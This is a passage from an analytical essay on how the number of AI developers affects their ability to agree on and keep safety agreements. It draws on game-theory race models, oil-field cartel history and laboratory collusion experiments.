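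- **Let the group decide.** If five developers each have a 5% chance of error and accept a majority vote, the chance of a wrong decision to proceed falls from 23% to about 0.1%. Even a rule that the tallest person decides would remove the bias towards action, although nobody would accept it.

A forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, objects that people who acted without society's consent have mostly done good. Bostrom and colleagues concede that history doesn't clearly favour conformity, and discuss Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War when most colleagues with access would presumably have voted against it. But they suggest that people may remember successful mavericks better than those who did damage, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The objection is strongest for whistleblowing, so an agreement could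 leave any developer free to publish a warning while requiring a joint decision before a dangerous training run.

The curse also works in reverse, when one party can block something good. Under a unanimity rule, a developer that underestimates the value of an agreement can block it, just as a permanent member of the UN Security Council can veto a resolution. The same rule that protects the group from one reckless member therefore exposes it to a refusal by one member who is overcautious or mistaken.

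### Majority votes and delegation

In *A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions*, another chapter of their book, available on Econlib, Buchanan and Tullock compare two costs to determine how many people should have to agree to a decision. As that number rises, the cost of reaching a decision grows, while the cost of being bound by a decision one dislikes falls and disappears under unanimity. The best rule is the one with the lowest total cost.

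For example, suppose that reaching a decision among five developers costs 6 if three must agree, 10 if four must, and 20 if all five must. Suppose the expected harm to members who lose the vote is 12, 5 and 0 under the same three rules. The totals are 18, 15 and 20, so the group should require four votes.

Such a rule changes how the difficulty of reaching agreement grows with the number of developers. If each developer independently has a 90% chance of voting yes, five developers have a 92% chance of producing at least four yes votes. Sixteen have a 93% chance of producing at least 13, which is about the same proportion. If the vote must be unanimous, the chance of agreement falls from 59% with five developers to 19% with sixteen. A majority rule also weakens hold-outs, because the others can proceed without a member that asks for too much. Delegating every decision to one person or body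 would cut bargaining costs further, but would give members the least protection against decisions that hurt them.

When Miller and Vanberg's students used majority voting, 88% of first proposals passed in groups of three and 75% in groups of seven. Both rates were higher than under unanimity in groups of the same size. But in the groups of seven, 45% of proposals gave money to only four people, just enough to win, and nothing to the other three.

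A company that expects to be one of those three may never join, or may quit, so majority voting works best once everyone has accepted the rules. The European Union is an encouraging example. Its governments effectively needed unanimity to pass laws until a 1987 treaty introduced voting by qualified majority, a threshold above one half. Hundreds of laws followed and the single market was complete within five years, according to *Veto Players and Institutional Analysis* (Tsebelis 2000). Developers could similarly sign the main terms unanimously and leave later details, such as updates to a list of dangerous tests, to a vote. A key developer could still leave after losing a vote, so votes shouldn't cover anything that would make leaving worthwhile.

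### What makes extra members less costly

Developers' judgements are unlikely to be independent, because developers read the same research, hire each other's staff and in some cases share investors. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic, and Google has invested in it. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that in September 2026 Amodei and Altman both said AI development needs to slow down. Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk supported Amodei's call, according to Business Today. This is some evidence that their judgements are correlated, though agreeing that a slowdown is needed is much easier than agreeing on its terms.

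Suppose that all the developers reach the same verdict half the time and decide independently the other half. The chance that everyone consents is then 75% with five developers and 64% with nine, a drop of about 10 points, compared with 20 if they always decided independently. With five developers, the chance that at least one wrongly goes ahead is also lower, at 14% instead of 23%. But when they all make the same mistake, all five go ahead and nobody is left to object.

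A dominant member or a common regulator can also help. Libecap and Wiggins tested this using the history of five oil fields in Texas and Oklahoma from 1926 to 1935. Pumping too fast reduced the pressure underground and left oil trapped, so the companies on a field gained if they all pumped more slowly. The effective number in the table is the measure introduced earlier for chip shares, calculated here from each company's share of the wells.

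| Field | Effective number of companies | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Yates | 1.9 | Private agreement within two months, with full compliance |
| Oklahoma City | 5.0 | Private agreement within a month, but violations later made state rules necessary |
| Hendrick | 10.0 | No private agreement; companies complied under state control |
| Seminole | 14.0 | No private agreement; companies complied under state control |
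| East Texas | 64.6 | No private agreement; output limits worked only under military occupation and later federal controls |

At the Yates oil field, one company owned 71% of the wells at first. A company that large bears most of the damage from its own pumping, so it has a reason to hold back and to persuade others to do the same. State enforcement then made restraint possible on fields where the companies couldn't arrange it themselves. Libecap and Wiggins put the limit for private agreements at an effective number of about 5 companies, and the limit for ordinary state enforcement at about 10 to 12.

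Measured by chips, the five largest American AI developers have an effective number of 4.5, just within the limit for a private agreement. This is mildly encouraging, but the limit is imprecise because it comes from only five oil fields, and training runs are harder for inspectors to see than wells. None of the five developers dominates as the largest company at Yates did, so Oklahoma City is the closer match. There, the number of companies rose by 57 in a little over two years, and the private agreement failed.

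### Number or difference?

The oil fields with more companies also had more small companies, whose interests differed from those of large ones. A small company could drain oil from under its neighbours' land, so it gained from fast pumping. Libecap and Wiggins found published reports of 16 companies that challenged or broke the rules at Oklahoma City, and all 16 were small. The differences between companies may therefore have ruined the agreements as much as the number of companies did.

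Data on trade negotiations can help separate the effect of the number of parties from the effect of their differences. In *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, Moser and Rose studied 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months to negotiate. By their estimates, doubling the number of countries cuts the chance that unfinished talks conclude in any given month by about 36%. Having countries from different regions cuts it by about half, as much as nearly tripling the number of countries. The study covers only talks that ended in a deal, so it may understate both effects. Still, it suggests that having more parties slows agreement even apart from their differences, and that adding one very different party can slow it more than adding several similar ones.

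Tsebelis explains why with a model of veto players. Suppose every developer now waits 14 days before using a new model for AI research, and each will accept any change that brings the wait closer to the one it prefers. Ten developers prefer waits of between 50 and 70 days. The one that prefers 50 would accept anything between 14 and 86 days, because 86 is as far above 50 as 14 is below it. The other nine would accept that whole range too, so the ten could agree on any wait within it.

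If there were only two developers, one preferring 60 days and the other no wait at all, the first would accept only a longer wait than today's and the second only a shorter one, so no change would suit both. Adding an eleventh developer to the group of ten wouldn't rule out any possible deal if that developer also preferred a wait of between 50 and 70 days. Tsebelis calls this absorption, because the new party's veto makes no difference.

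The model leaves out hold-outs and bargains across several issues. The eleventh developer could still demand concessions for its consent, and the two hostile developers might agree if the first developer offered something else in return, such as access to its safety tools. Even so, the model suggests that how far a newcomer's preferred terms lie outside the existing members' range is more useful for an organiser to ask about than the number of developers.

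Some newcomers' views would be far from those of the leaders. Aidan Gomez, who runs the smaller AI company Cohere, has argued that the leaders' calls for stricter safety could help them keep their lead by letting them set the rules for everyone else, according to InfoCom's *OpenAI, Anthropic και DeepMind συνεργάζονται για την ασφάλεια της AI* (2026). A developer that shares this view might refuse rules that three or four leaders could accept quite easily.

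A deal between the US and Chinese governments would need only two parties, but InfoCom reports that Trump has rejected a slowdown, saying it would let China get ahead. If each government mainly wants to stay ahead of the other, an agreement between them could be harder to reach than one among all the American developers.

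## Whether developers would keep an agreement, and how much risk rivals add

A developer that has signed an agreement can still break it. It might secretly start a forbidden training run because the run would earn it more than keeping the agreement. Its decision depends on how the other developers would respond, how soon they would do so, and how much it cares about what happens after that.

More developers can make this temptation stronger or weaker, depending on the terms. Each additional developer makes the agreement harder to keep if they are all holding back from a contest that only one can win, but can make it easier to keep if each developer's restraint benefits all the others.

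### The patience threshold

Suppose developers decide in every period whether to keep an agreement, and one breach ends it for good. Each developer's payoff per period is:

- C while everyone keeps the agreement
- D in the period when it breaks the agreement and the others keep it
- P after the agreement has collapsed

Developers care less about later payoffs than about immediate ones. Let δ, a number between 0 and 1, be the weight a developer gives to next period's payoff relative to this period's. The period after that gets a weight of δ², and so on. Keeping the agreement forever is worth C/(1 − δ), while breaking it is worth D now plus δP/(1 − δ) later. Keeping it pays if

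δ ≥ (D − C) / (D − P)

The right-hand side is the patience threshold, the least weight a developer must give to the future for keeping the agreement to be in its interest. If the threshold is low, even an impatient developer will keep the agreement.

In a winner-takes-all contest, n developers share a market worth 1 per period, so C is 1/n. A developer that breaks the agreement takes the whole market once, so D is 1. The developers then compete so hard that nobody earns anything, so P is 0. The threshold is therefore 1 − 1/n, which is 0.5 for two developers, 0.8 for five and 0.9 for ten. Each additional member reduces what a developer earns by keeping the agreement, but the reward for breaking it stays the same. In research on price-fixing, *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, lists the number of competitors first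 among the relevant factors.

A period here is the time the others need to discover a breach and respond. Suppose a company values a dollar next year at 83 cents today, and there is a 30% chance each year that the contest ends, perhaps because somebody wins. If a period is a year, δ is 0.83 × 0.7, or about 0.58, and the agreement could hold with two developers but not with three. If it is a month, δ is about 0.96, and the agreement could hold with as many as 22. An organiser who can't control the number of developers could therefore get much of the benefit of a smaller group by detecting breaches faster.

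This assumes that a month's breach brings only a month's profit. If a secret training run could put a developer permanently ahead, the others couldn't punish it afterwards, and even perfect patience wouldn't sustain the agreement. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* similarly warns that rapid progress could make AI development more like a game played once.

### When additional members help

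Suppose a developer that shows restraint loses 1 and gives every developer, including itself, a benefit of m. With m = 0.6, no developer would show restraint on its own, because it would lose 1 to gain 0.6. But if all n show restraint, each has a net gain of 0.6n − 1, which is 0.2 with two developers and 2 with five.

Here C is nm − 1, D is (n − 1)m and P is 0, so the patience threshold is

(1 − m) / (m(n − 1))

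With m = 0.6, the threshold falls from 0.67 for two developers to 0.17 for five. A developer that breaches the agreement saves 0.4 however many members there are, but it risks losing the benefits of the others' restraint, which grow with each new member.

The result depends on m staying the same as the group grows. If each act of restraint instead produces a total benefit of 1.2 that the members must divide, the threshold rises again.

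| Developers | Winner takes all | Benefit of 0.6 to every developer | Total benefit of 1.2, divided equally |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.79 |
| 10 | 0.90 | 0.07 | 0.81 |

Pecorino (1999), in *The effect of group size on public good provision*, found the same fall in the threshold in a more general model. If the amount of the shared benefit stays fixed, the threshold approaches zero as the group grows, so in theory even a very large group can cooperate.

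I doubt that real groups would do as well as this, because the calculation assumes that a single breach makes everyone else give up the agreement, and that threat becomes less believable as the group grows. With ten developers, nine loyal members would each still gain 4.4 by carrying on without the tenth, and they would lose all of that if they abandoned the agreement to punish one free rider. If they carried on, the free rider would get 5.4 in every period instead of the 5 it got as a member, so it would gain by breaking the agreement however patient it was.

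Wang and Zudenkova (2014) also found two opposite effects in groups whose members are sometimes unable to contribute. An additional member strengthens the incentive to contribute in relatively small groups, while the temptation to free ride is stronger in relatively large ones.

### Which case describes AI development

The economist Mancur Olson explained the difference between the two cases in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965). He is best known for arguing that large groups provide too little of what their members all want, because each member receives only a small fraction of the benefit from its own effort. In a small group, one member may benefit enough to make providing it alone worthwhile. But Olson also distinguished between benefits that are fixed in supply and benefits that grow with the group. Companies that act together to keep a price high have to share a limited number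 of sales, so they want the group to be small. People lobbying for a lower tax lose nothing when others join, and the newcomers can share the expense.

An agreement between AI developers would involve both kinds of benefit. Customers, investors' money and first place are limited, so a slowdown looks more like the winner-takes-all contest. But one developer can use knowledge about safety, such as a warning, without making it less useful to another.

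Suppose developers agree to share incident reports, and that each loses 1 in staff time and embarrassment by writing a report and gains 0.6 from reading each of the others' reports. With two developers, each loses 1 and gains 0.6, so the agreement isn't worth having. With five, each gains 2.4, and the patience threshold is 1/2.4, or 0.42. With ten, the threshold falls to 0.19, so an organiser of this kind of agreement should welcome new members.

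For a slowdown, the earlier two-developer table is a better guide. In that table, a lone racer gets 80 from a market worth 100, and the added risk costs each developer 40 if everyone races. The patience threshold is 0.2. Suppose more developers join while the market, the lone racer's 80 and the total risk stay the same, so that each of n racers adds 40/n of risk. The threshold then rises to 0.45 for three developers, 0.57 for five and 0.62 for ten. Most of the increase comes from the first few developers to join, so adding a fourth raises the threshold more than adding a tenth.

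Each developer that runs poorly contained experiments might instead add a separate chance of an accident. One developer's restraint would then protect the others as much in a group of ten as in a group of two. In that respect, containment rules are closer to the case where having more developers helps, though a developer can still gain customers by skipping them.

### A race without an agreement

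The patience threshold shows when developers would keep an agreement, but not how much danger they would be in without one. The best-known model of that danger is in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), where n teams race to build the first powerful AI and only the winner's precautions matter.

Each team's capability is a random number between 0 and a maximum µ, with every value equally likely. Each team then chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI is a success with probability s and a disaster otherwise.

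If a team wins without causing a disaster, it gets a payoff of 1 and each losing team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. A disaster gives everyone 0. With e = 0 the teams don't mind who wins, and with e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for them as a disaster.

The outcome also depends on what the teams know. Armstrong and colleagues considered three conditions:

- **No information.** Nobody knows any team's capability, even their own. All teams choose the same safety, µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.
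- **Private information.** Each team knows only its own capability, x, and chooses a safety of x/(en − e + 1), again up to 1. Stronger teams therefore take more care.
- **Public information.** Everyone knows every team's capability. The leader's safety is its lead over the second team divided by enmity, up to 1.

The public result follows from the second team's choice. Call the leader's safety s and its advantage in capability Δ. To overtake, the second team must cut its own safety to just below s − Δ, which gives it an expected payoff of almost s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it expects (1 − e)s. Overtaking is therefore worthwhile only if s is greater than Δ/e, so the leader can choose a safety of up to Δ/e without giving the second team a reason to overtake.

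For example, if the top two teams have capabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the lead is 0.3. With full enmity, the leader's safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. If enmity is 0.5, the leader can raise its safety to 0.6, and the chance of disaster falls to 40%.

If capabilities range from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1). With full enmity this is also the leader's average safety, so the average risk of disaster is

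1 − 1/(n + 1) = n/(n + 1)

The risk is 67% with two teams, 83% with five and 91% with ten. Armstrong and colleagues' general formula, 1 − µ/(e(n + 1)) for µ ≤ e, gives the same figures. A single team would have nobody to race and would choose complete safety, so the first rival adds 67 percentage points of risk. The next three rivals together add 17, and a sixth team adds only about two.

Enmity matters as much as the number of teams. With five teams, reducing enmity from 1 to 0.5 lowers the risk from 83% to 67%, the same as cutting the number of teams from five to two. Armstrong and colleagues suggest that teams could reduce enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries, agreeing on common aims or merging, which would also reduce the number of teams.

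Additional teams don't always raise the risk. The table gives the formulas' results for two situations. In the first, capability matters little compared with cutting corners, and enmity is at its maximum. In the second, capability matters much more and enmity is moderate.

| What teams know | µ = 1, e = 1: two teams | µ = 1, e = 1: five teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5: two teams | µ = 5, e = 0.5: five teams |
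|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50% | 80% | 0% | 0% |
| Their own capability | 67% | 83% | 3% | 1% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 10% | 22% |

With private information and a high µ, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3% to about 1%, because only weak teams take risks and a weak team is less likely to win when there are five. With no information, additional teams make no difference as long as µ is at least en, since everyone then chooses complete safety.

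AI developers are probably closest to the public condition, because they release their systems and outsiders rank them within days. In that condition, additional teams raise the risk in both halves of the table. But the model gives every newcomer a random level of capability, possibly the highest, whereas real newcomers usually start behind. If a new team is weaker than the existing second team, neither the lead nor the leader's safety changes. Moonshot, for example, was further behind OpenAI than Google was in May 2026, so in this model its presence would have made no difference to OpenAI's precautions.

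A lead may not always make the leader more careful. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states by Stafford and colleagues, a larger gap lowers the risk when enmity is low but raises it when enmity is high, as summarised in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023). *Safety Not Guaranteed* concludes that a weak or only moderately hostile follower won't use a risky technology unless it catches up. Laboratory evidence also suggests watching the followers. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind tended more strongly to choose the unsafe option.

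### Whether openness makes races more dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues concluded that teams are often safer when they know less about each other. This would make an agreement harder to design, since most of the proposed terms require developers to reveal more.

The conclusion depends on the highest score always winning. In a model of two states by Emery-Xu and colleagues, a weaker state can instead win by luck. They call a race decisive if a small lead in performance greatly increases the chance of winning. Decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners improves a state's chances more. Public information is riskier than private information only in highly decisive races. In less decisive ones, rivals compete less when they discover they are far apart, and this outweighs the extra danger when they discover they are close.

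The American and Soviet missile race illustrates the danger of secrecy. In the late 1950s the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted about missile production, and the US Air Force privately believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States rushed to build its own missiles. In 1961 it learned that the Soviet Union had four missiles, compared with its own 40.

The AI race looks less decisive, at least commercially, because OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all been at or near the top since 2025 and customers can switch to whichever model is best. If so, disclosure would probably reduce the risk, but it would be more dangerous if developers came to believe that whoever first automates AI research will win for good.

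### Models with more developers

Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) has the most detailed recent model that varies the number of competitors. Neither Emery-Xu and colleagues nor Stafford and colleagues varied it. In Gan's model, companies go through a "takeoff", from AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company decides how much of its computing power to spend on making its models more capable. Arriving earlier improves its odds of winning a commercial prize, but going faster leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe at any company destroys the value of every company.

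Gan calculates how much an extra month of delay must reduce the danger before a company will accept it. The minimum reduction is

Nr + κ(N − 1)π

where N is the number of companies, r is the monthly rate at which they discount the future, κ is how strongly the prize depends on arriving early, and π is the prize's share of the industry's value. The first term grows with N because each company counts only its own share of the danger that its speed creates. The second grows because each company has more rivals to take the prize from.

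With Gan's numbers, two companies accept a month's delay only if it cuts the accumulated danger by at least 5.0 percentage points. With three companies the threshold is 8.3 points, and with four it is 10.6. A common rule that maximised the companies' joint value would require a cut of only 0.25 points.

| | Computing power spent on capability | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
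| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
| Two companies racing | 11% | 28 months | 53% |
| Three companies racing | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five companies racing | 95% | 15 months | 81% |

The figures for three companies are inputs that Gan took from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, so they aren't evidence that AI is this dangerous. The model is useful for showing how the risk changes with the number of companies. As in the older model, the first few rivals add most of the danger. A fifth company adds none, because with four, the companies already spend everything on capability except the 5% that the model reserves for safety.

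Again, reducing the value of arriving first lowers the risk about as much as removing a competitor. If the prize depends half as strongly on speed, three companies face a 49% chance of catastrophe, slightly below the chance for two companies with the full dependence on speed. Even a common rule that delays arrival by at most a year lowers the chance for three companies from 75% to 47%.

Gan finds two exceptions to the rule that companies race harder when there are more of them. The first is when each company adds a fixed amount of danger, so a newcomer no longer dilutes the others' share of the total. Each company may then slow down as others join, although the total risk still rises in every case Gan calculated as the number of companies grows from one to five. The second exception is complete openness. If every company published its findings about capability immediately, nobody could get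 ahead and each would bear the full danger of its own research, so they would slow to the pace of the common rule. This is a limiting case and hardly a practical policy, because real releases come late and leave things out, and foreign rivals can read them too.

The number of companies also affects how rivals respond when one of them slows down a little. In Gan's model with N companies, the rivals slow down too if the prize is more than N(N − 2) times the value that each surviving company keeps whether or not it wins. Otherwise they speed up. The condition always holds with two companies, but the prize must be more than three times that value with three companies and more than 15 times with five. A slowdown by one developer is therefore less likely to spread in a larger group.

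Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, reach a similar conclusion about the number of companies using a different model. They divide a fixed pool of resources among the companies, each of which splits its share between speed and safety. With more companies, more of the pool goes to speed and the risk of catastrophe rises. Gan gives every new company its own computing power, but this result doesn't depend on newcomers bringing more chips.

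They also identify a critical number of companies, below which each can expect to gain from reaching artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches people at a wide range of tasks. With more companies than that, they all keep racing even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a company whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. Companies in a group that large might welcome a rule that stops them all, so agreement becomes more valuable as the other obstacles to it grow.

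Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, unlike Gan, expect rivals to slow down when one company credibly commits to more caution. The two models support the same view of how the number of developers matters, but they differ on how much good a single careful developer can do.

Competition can even make companies too slow to release AI. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) studies when companies release AI whose safety is uncertain. An advantage for the first to release can cause a race to the bottom, but companies may also wait in order to learn from their rivals' experiments. The race is more likely when the companies' technologies are similar, and the leading AI models are built in much the same way. Waiting is therefore probably the smaller problem among the leading companies, though it may be common among those behind them.

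### When restraint pays without enforcement

All this could make restraint look hopeless without a strong agreement, but a large enough danger changes the game. In *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a philosophy teacher compares two sides that can each build superintelligence or hold back. If only one builds it, that side either wins or causes a disaster that destroys both. Building alone is a bad bet if the chance of disaster exceeds

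W / (W + L)

where W is the gain from winning and L is the loss from disaster. If disaster is nine times as bad as winning is good, this critical chance is 10%. Above it, each side prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag only if all of them stay at their posts.

The formula doesn't contain the number of developers, so this incentive to hold back could survive in a large group. But it is harder to be confident that every developer in a large group will hold back. Suppose a developer will hold back only if it is at least two-thirds sure that all the others will. If it is 90% sure of each rival, and their decisions are independent, it is 73% sure that three rivals will all hold back but only 66% sure that four will. Adding the fourth rival therefore makes it race, even though no developer's preferences have changed.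 Verification that raised its confidence in each rival to 95% would make it 81% sure of all four.

In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked whether two companies that care only about profit would slow down without a government or a contract. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and the risk of disaster grows as the best AI gets further ahead of that research. When the danger is low, the companies race. When it's high, they keep to the pace of safety research. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each company expects of the other. Faster safety research and greater patience both favour restraint.

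Two companies may prefer restraint only when the danger is very high. Suppose racing together would make both companies' profits grow by 50% a year, and safety research advances half as fast as AI can. Fudenberg and Koh's formulas then imply that the companies are better off pacing themselves only if racing carries a risk equivalent to at least one disaster every four years. Executives who also cared about the harm to others would accept restraint at a much lower risk.

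Restraint is also harder to sustain if companies can hide their best systems until release, because a company that cheats can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Slow detection causes the same problem in the repeated contest. Fudenberg and Koh didn't vary the number of companies, so their model doesn't show whether five could sustain restraint as two can.

### Conditions other than number

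Askell, Brundage and Hadfield left the effect of the number of developers to future research. Three of their five conditions for cooperation lower the patience threshold: a smaller gain from exploiting others' caution (lower D), a worse outcome after cooperation collapses (lower P) and a better outcome when everyone cooperates (higher C).

OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019) gives examples from other industries. A company that ignores the standard for USB connectors gains very little, because its product won't fit most devices. An AI developer might likewise gain little from breaking a safety agreement if large customers refused to buy from developers without a clean audit. The example of shared losses is the nuclear industry, which set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, after the Three Mile Island accident in 1979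 damaged trust in every operator.

The institute has a better reputation than Responsible Care, the chemical industry's equivalent. *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* suggests that this may be because the institute has an agreement with the government's nuclear regulator, which can monitor the programme and impose real penalties. An AI standards body that had to rely on its members' goodwill would be more like Responsible Care.

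The remaining two conditions are trust and a small loss for a developer that ends up cooperating alone. Neither appears in the formula for the patience threshold, which assumes that everyone has already started to cooperate. They matter more at the start, when a developer doesn't know whether the others will join. The European Union's requirement that manufacturers use lead-free solder kept this loss small, because a company that didn't comply couldn't sell its products there, so those that did had little to fear from it. Askell and colleagues also recommend opening up in small steps, so that no single step offers a large reward for cheating and each one gives the other developers a reason to trust the next.

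Some conditions make cooperation harder however many developers there are. Closely matched competitors gain more by cutting corners on safety, and the leading AI developers are very closely matched. Disagreement about the danger also makes cooperation harder, because a company that sees little risk expects to lose less by breaking the agreement, and more cautious companies know this.

The slowdown example roughly shows how these conditions compare in effect with the number of developers. With five developers, the patience threshold was 0.57, and a lone racer made 72 after its share of the risk. If penalties and lost customers reduced that to 50, the threshold would fall to 0.43. Removing two of the five developers instead would lower it slightly less, to 0.45.

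## Checking the estimate against experiments and cartels

In the models, a slowdown gets harder to maintain as the first few developers join, while sharing safety knowledge gets easier. Economists have tested versions of both predictions in laboratories, mostly on students playing for small sums, and others have studied companies that secretly fixed prices. The evidence broadly supports the predictions. In the laboratory, however, whether the parties can talk to each other matters at least as much as how many there are, and the formula for the patience threshold doesn't account for this.

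### Slowdowns and competing firms

A slowdown resembles a market in which a few firms would all earn more if they all produced less. In a common experiment, students play the firms and choose how much to produce. If everyone produces little, the price stays high, but each firm can earn more by producing extra while the others hold back. Economists call it tacit collusion when firms hold back without discussing it.

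Steffen Huck, Hans-Theo Normann and Jörg Oechssler (2004) compared experimental markets of two to five firms and found that pairs colluded more than groups of four. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined the results of earlier experiments and ran two of their own with 368 participants. Tacit collusion fell from two firms to three, and again from three to four. The second drop is probably small, since Horstmann's earlier doctoral thesis, *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries* (2016), found markets of three and four firms equally competitive.

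Practice seems to help only the smallest groups collude. Friedman, Huck and colleagues had firms play 1,200 rounds. The firms competed hard for about 50 rounds, then gradually held back until pairs were colluding almost fully and groups of three had moved much of the way there. When Oechssler, Roomets and Roth repeated the experiment, pairs did the same, but no market of four firms became permanently collusive.

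These results suggest that two or three developers might be able to slow down just by watching each other. That could be enough for a three-month slowdown, which needed three developers in May 2026, but not for a one-year slowdown. Public promises might not add much. In *The Relative Efficacy of Price Announcements and Express Communication for Collusion*, non-binding price announcements helped firms settle on a high price only when there were two firms and they were alike. AI developers differ a lot in chips and capability.

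Larger groups may collude less because each firm has more to gain from cheating, or because each is less confident that all the others will hold back. An organiser would want to know which, because penalties reduce the gain from cheating, while talks and verification build confidence.

Hanaki and Masiliūnas tested this with 360 participants in *Market Concentration and Incentives to Collude in Cournot Oligopoly Experiments* (2021). With ordinary payoffs, markets of four firms produced 30% more than theory predicts for firms that don't cooperate, while markets of two produced only 2% more. Hanaki and Masiliūnas then adjusted the payoffs so that the rewards for colluding and cheating were the same in markets of two, three and four firms. With this change, average output was within 2% of the prediction at every market size, so the number of firms didn't seem to matter.

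But that also means the firms in the adjusted markets hardly colluded on average, so adding firms could not reduce collusion much. Individual firms still held back more often in pairs (5.8 rounds out of 20) than in groups of four (3.0 rounds).

An experiment with a higher baseline of cooperation had a different result. In *Cooperation in Multiplayer Dilemmas*, Martínez-Martínez and Normann (2025) had 142 people play repeated prisoner's dilemmas in groups of two, three, four, six and nine. They set the payoffs so that the patience threshold was the same for every group size, and made the games long enough to put everyone well above it. When players could only cooperate or defect, cooperation still fell from 57% in pairs to 13% in groups of nine. Pairs and groups of three learned to cooperate over the session, but larger groups didn't and lost almost all their cooperation within the first minute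 of a game.

Since the incentives hadn't changed, Martínez-Martínez and Normann attribute the fall to greater doubt about what the others would do. Five developers might therefore fail to keep a slowdown even if they met the patience threshold for one. The players in the experiment could see how many others were cooperating but not who had defected, and they might have done better with more information. An AI agreement that identified the offender would avoid this problem.

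In another version, players could also cooperate partially, and cooperation fell sharply. People apparently used partial cooperation to retaliate rather than to build trust gradually. This is a reason to prefer a waiting period, which a developer either observes or breaks, to a promise to slow down somewhat.

### How much talking helps

Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. tacit collusion*, varied the number of firms and whether they could talk. They put 168 students into markets of two, four, six and eight firms. Each firm named a price between 0 and 100 and had no production costs. The firm with the lowest price won all the customers, and firms that tied for lowest shared them. The students decided in silence in one part of the experiment, and in the other they could exchange typed messages for a minute before each round.

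This is a winner-takes-all contest, so the patience threshold is 1 − 1/n, as given earlier. After the 20th round, the game had a 5/6 chance of continuing for another round, which corresponds to a patience of 0.83. The last column of the table gives the average number of rounds for which every firm kept to a price of 100 when the firms could talk.

| Firms | Patience threshold | Price without talking | Price with talking | Gain from talking | Length of agreements |
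|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 50.4 | 93.5 | 43 | 10.8 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 6.0 | 81.3 | 75 | 16.0 |
| 6 | 0.83 | 2.5 | 65.0 | 63 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.88 | 1.1 | 55.2 | 54 | 3.6 |

According to the formula, firms in markets of four were patient enough to collude, but their price fell to 6 when they couldn't talk. Firms in markets of eight weren't patient enough, but when they could talk they kept an average price of 55, slightly above what pairs managed without talking. Talking therefore did more for a group of eight than cutting it to two firms would have.

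The number of firms still mattered when they could talk. Prices were lower in markets with more firms, and agreements among six or eight firms lasted much less time than those among four. But there were only six markets of each size, and their prices varied widely, so the only clear price difference was between markets of two and eight firms. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, ran a similar comparison of markets with two, four and six firms, in which firms chose how much to produce. Pairs again colluded more easily than larger groups when firms couldn't talk, but the number of firms made no significant difference when they could.

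For a slowdown among five or six developers, the result for groups of four to six is probably the most useful. Such groups cooperate very little when they can only watch each other, and much more when they talk often. A single summit might not be enough, since these students could talk before every decision and used the time both to agree on a price and to settle disputes. Fonseca and Normann counted 19 cases in which a firm undercut an agreed price of 100, and in eight of them the group kept the price from falling further in the next round.

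One market of eight shows how this can fail. All eight firms charged 100 for 12 rounds, until one charged 99. Another firm threatened a price war, the offender apologised, and everyone agreed to carry on. In the next round the offender undercut again, as did a second firm, and a third followed a round later. Each time, firms threatened to retaliate, but some argued that everybody would earn more by returning to 100. Two firms finally cut their price to zero, but the agreement never recovered, and the price averaged 38 over the last seven rounds. As in the earlier example with ten developers, the threat of punishment wasn't believable.

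Talking can also have a lasting effect. Fonseca and Normann let some groups of four exchange messages in the first half of the experiment but not the second. Their average price in the silent half was 67, compared with 6 for groups that hadn't yet talked. The price drifted down over time, and this comparison also rests on only six markets of each kind. Still, the result gives some reason to start talks early, even if competition lawyers or a change of management might later interrupt them.

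### Security standards and the weakest member

Some precautions protect a group only as well as its least careful member applies them. If developers tell each other how to get round their models' safeguards so that all of them can repair the flaws, a thief can learn these methods by breaking into just one company, and the others' spending on security achieves little.

John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil (1990) studied this problem by comparing pairs with groups of about fifteen. Each player chose an effort from 1 to 7 and earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents for each unit of the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents for each unit of their own. Each player got $1.30 if everyone chose 7, and 70 cents if everyone chose 1. But a player who chose 7 when somebody else chose 1 got only 10 cents.

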